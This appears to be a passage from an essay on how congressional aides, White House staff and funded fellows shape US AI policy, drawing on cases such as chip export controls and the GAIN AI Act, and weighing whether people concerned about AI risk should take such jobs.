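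*How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues, 2018) cites McCrain (2018) as finding that members of Congress whose aides had more combined experience tended to be more effective. This is a correlation, and effective members may find it easier to keep good aides. According to Kao and Ji, a later version of Crosson and colleagues' work found that experienced aides help new members and committee chairs, but not the average member.

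*Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker*, an article on LegBranch, compares the effectiveness of caucus leaders before and after they lost staff. In 1995 the House abolished a group of caucus organisations that had their own aides. The leaders did not choose to lose these aides, which makes the comparison more convincing than one based on hiring. But control of the House changed in the same year, and that also affects how many bills a member can pass.

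None of these studies is about AI. The two largest cover only the personal offices of House members, not the committees, BIS or the White House, where officials settle much of AI policy. They also measure how much legislation an office produces or how its member votes. Those measures could miss an aide's most important contribution to an AI bill, which might be a single threshold or exception.

Kao and Ji found that members themselves explain most of the left-right difference between bills, while aides explain about 80% of the difference on a second scale, which captures issues that divide the parties less. Frontier AI safety has been one of these issues. The FRONTIER Act, for example, has sponsors from both parties. Aides may therefore have had more influence over AI safety than over taxes or abortion, and they would lose some of that influence if AI became a normal partisan dispute. This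 is speculative, because the second scale statistically summarizes many votes and doesn't measure views on AI.

### Presidents and lobbyists

An aide's advice has no effect if someone more powerful reverses the decision. In early 2025, officials spent months preparing export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip. WBHM's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, an NPR report from that April, says that the White House put the plan on hold after Jensen Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Florida club. The Commerce Department restricted the chip later that month anyway. Fox Business' *Nvidia's chips to China* reports that the administration undid the restriction after Trump met Huang privately. The officials' preparation probably allowed the department to act so quickly, but the restriction lasted only about three months.

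Trump also made the main decision on the more powerful H200 that December, after officials had considered options from a complete ban to unlimited exports, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025).

Congressional staff had a similar experience with the GAIN AI Act, a measure from Republican Senator Jim Banks. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before getting a licence to sell them to China or certain other countries. Chipmakers would also have had to show that foreign buyers were not getting better prices, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*.

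The GAIN AI Act was in a good position in the autumn of 2025. The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee had put its text in his own package of amendments to the defence bill, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reports that the Senate passed the text but the House version of the bill did not contain it. Negotiators therefore had to decide whether to keep it.

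Nvidia lobbied against the act, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, urged Republican senators to drop it. Huang came to Washington on 3 December to see Trump and leading lawmakers. By then lawmakers had left the act out of the bill, a decision Huang called "wise", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*. A year later, Banks told Huang at a hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the act, Eastland reports.

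Lobbying probably wasn't the only reason for the defeat. Microsoft and Amazon, which are also rich and well connected, supported the act because it would have given them priority over Chinese buyers. The act also faced respectable arguments. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argued that it would speed up China's own AI efforts and keep American chipmakers from getting a fair market price. The White House's opposition may have mattered most, since Republicans controlled both chambers and had little desire to fight Trump over one amendment.

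The aides who worked on GAIN therefore had no effect on the law in 2025, though their work may have helped later. Banks returned in 2026 with the AI OVERWATCH Act, one of three chip bills now attached to the defence bill. In September, Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to have those provisions removed, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, which relays a Politico report. This time congressional leaders kept the provisions in the defence bill.

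The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* attributes the change mostly to Huang's disgrace and his admission under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. No aide could have planned the scandal, but Congress could act within weeks of it partly because aides had already written the bills.

### The dismissals at the National Security Council

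A President can also remove staff. On 22 January 2025, the third day of Trump's second term, the White House told 160 career officials on loan to the National Security Council (NSC) to clear their desks, according to *The Purge* (Curlee, 2026). Curlee ran the council's intelligence directorate and lost her job that April.

The April dismissals followed an Oval Office meeting between Trump and Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, who gave him a list of supposedly disloyal officials. Fortune (2025) reports that the White House then fired at least three senior officials, including David Feith, the senior director for technology and national security. Feith's office dealt with subjects such as chip controls. Trump denied that Loomer had anything to do with the firings, but said he would always let go of people who "may have loyalties to someone else", according to CBS News' *Trump National Security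 Council staffers purged, U.S. officials say*.

In May Trump removed the national security adviser and began a wider reorganisation. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported a plan to cut the National Security Council's staff of 350 by about half. Curlee says fewer than 50 policy experts were left by June. Sullivan, Lai and Drozdiak (2025) report in *Trump Administration Restaffs National Security Council After Cutting Its Size* that the White House later started hiring again.

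Curlee argues that the job requires knowledge that takes 12 to 18 months to acquire, such as how each department prepares its decisions, and that this knowledge was lost when the people who had it left. The White House fired her, so she has an obvious reason to think the dismissals were a mistake. Robert Greenway, who worked for the NSC in Trump's first term, takes the opposite view in The Daily Signal's *Inside Trump’s Shake-Up of the National Security Council*, saying that a President "must have" a loyal team to implement his policies. But Feith was a conservative Republican whom Trump had appointed, so the dismissals also removed people the administration had chosen.

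There seems to be no public evidence that Feith's removal changed chip policy. But his removal does show that an official can lose a senior post within months for reasons unrelated to the quality of his advice. Someone who takes such a job expecting to influence two years of decisions should allow for the risk of early removal in the first of the three guesses.

### Influence without election

The most basic objection to staff power is that nobody elected the staff. How strong this objection is depends on how an aide changes the outcome. She may serve her senator's aims better than a replacement would, for example by noticing that a company could get around a proposed chip limit. Or she may pursue aims of her own that the senator would reject if he understood the choice. Only the second is a problem for democracy, but outsiders usually can't tell which is happening.

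Defenders of staff reply that senators and secretaries can overrule or dismiss their aides, and that voters can remove a senator who chooses bad ones. The H20 and GAIN cases support the claim that senior officials can overrule or dismiss aides. The argument is weaker for decisions that nobody senior notices, such as a definition on page 90 of a bill.

Kao and Ji found evidence for both sides. They found that aides moderate the more extreme offices within each party, which many people would welcome. But aides' ideology, unlike members', doesn't closely follow how the district votes, so this moderation doesn't come from voters.

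Cutting staff would not necessarily give voters more influence, because members would probably rely more on lobbyists, who are also unelected and whom members can't fire.

### The dispute over funded fellows

In October 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying for AI fellows in federal agencies and in congressional offices that were working on AI rules. Horizon's main funder is Open Philanthropy, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance. Critics said the fellows directed Congress's attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. Some also suspected that AI licensing would benefit leading developers with ties to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and the organization gave OpenAI $30 million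 in 2017. Horizon said it did not direct its fellows' work or promote particular policies.

That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for another group of AI fellows, whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed in the Senate. The objection to outside funding therefore applies to industry at least as much as to people worried about AI risk. Outside funding for fellows continued after both disputes, and Horizon kept placing them.

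A funder can have influence without giving orders by choosing fellows who already agree with it. Offices can turn down a fellow they distrust, and Congress could make this easier by publishing who pays each fellow and which bills the fellow works on. Congress could also pay for technical fellows itself, which would cost very little relative to the federal budget.

### Later jobs in industry

The hope of a later job in industry can also affect aides' advice, even if nobody has offered them one. House aides often leave for lobbying jobs, according to Kao and Ji.

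Federal law bars senior congressional aides from lobbying their former offices for a year, but only if they earned at least three quarters of a member's salary. Members have long earned $174,000, which puts the threshold at $130,500, more than the median House legislative director earns. A lower threshold would cover more of the people who write bills, but it would also make their jobs less attractive. Some movement between government and industry is useful, since people who have worked for a developer know how reliable its safety claims are.

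### Should people worried about AI risk take these jobs?

Career advisers such as 80,000 Hours encourage people concerned about catastrophic AI risk to work in government. Their argument holds even if the chance of success is small. If a law could make a disaster less likely, a 3% chance of improving that law may be worth two years of someone's career. Few applicants understand both AI and legislation, so whoever took the job instead might know much less.

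Others see this as a form of capture. The term usually means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, but here the concern is that a small movement with shared beliefs and funders could gain control of the advice officials receive. In 2025, David Sacks made a related charge when he accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear.

The career argument also applies to anyone convinced of a cause, including someone who believes that regulation will let China take the lead in AI. And if the aide is wrong about the risk, they still have a 3% chance of changing a law, but the change would make it worse.

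When staff share an outlook, each has less individual effect on decisions, but the group has more influence. If most qualified applicants for AI jobs come from the same fellowships and have read the same papers, they would usually give the same advice, so hiring one over another makes little difference. Yet a senator who consults aides in five other offices may hear the same opinion five times and mistake it for independent agreement. If the aides all favour a compute threshold that will soon be out of date, nobody in those conversations is likely to object.

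People worried about AI risk would therefore probably do more good in offices where nobody shares their concern than in offices where several people already do. The same is true of sceptics. If a senator already has a fellow who worries about catastrophe, her office would gain more from an engineer who doubts the danger than from a second worried fellow, because she would then hear the arguments against the first fellow's advice before she votes.
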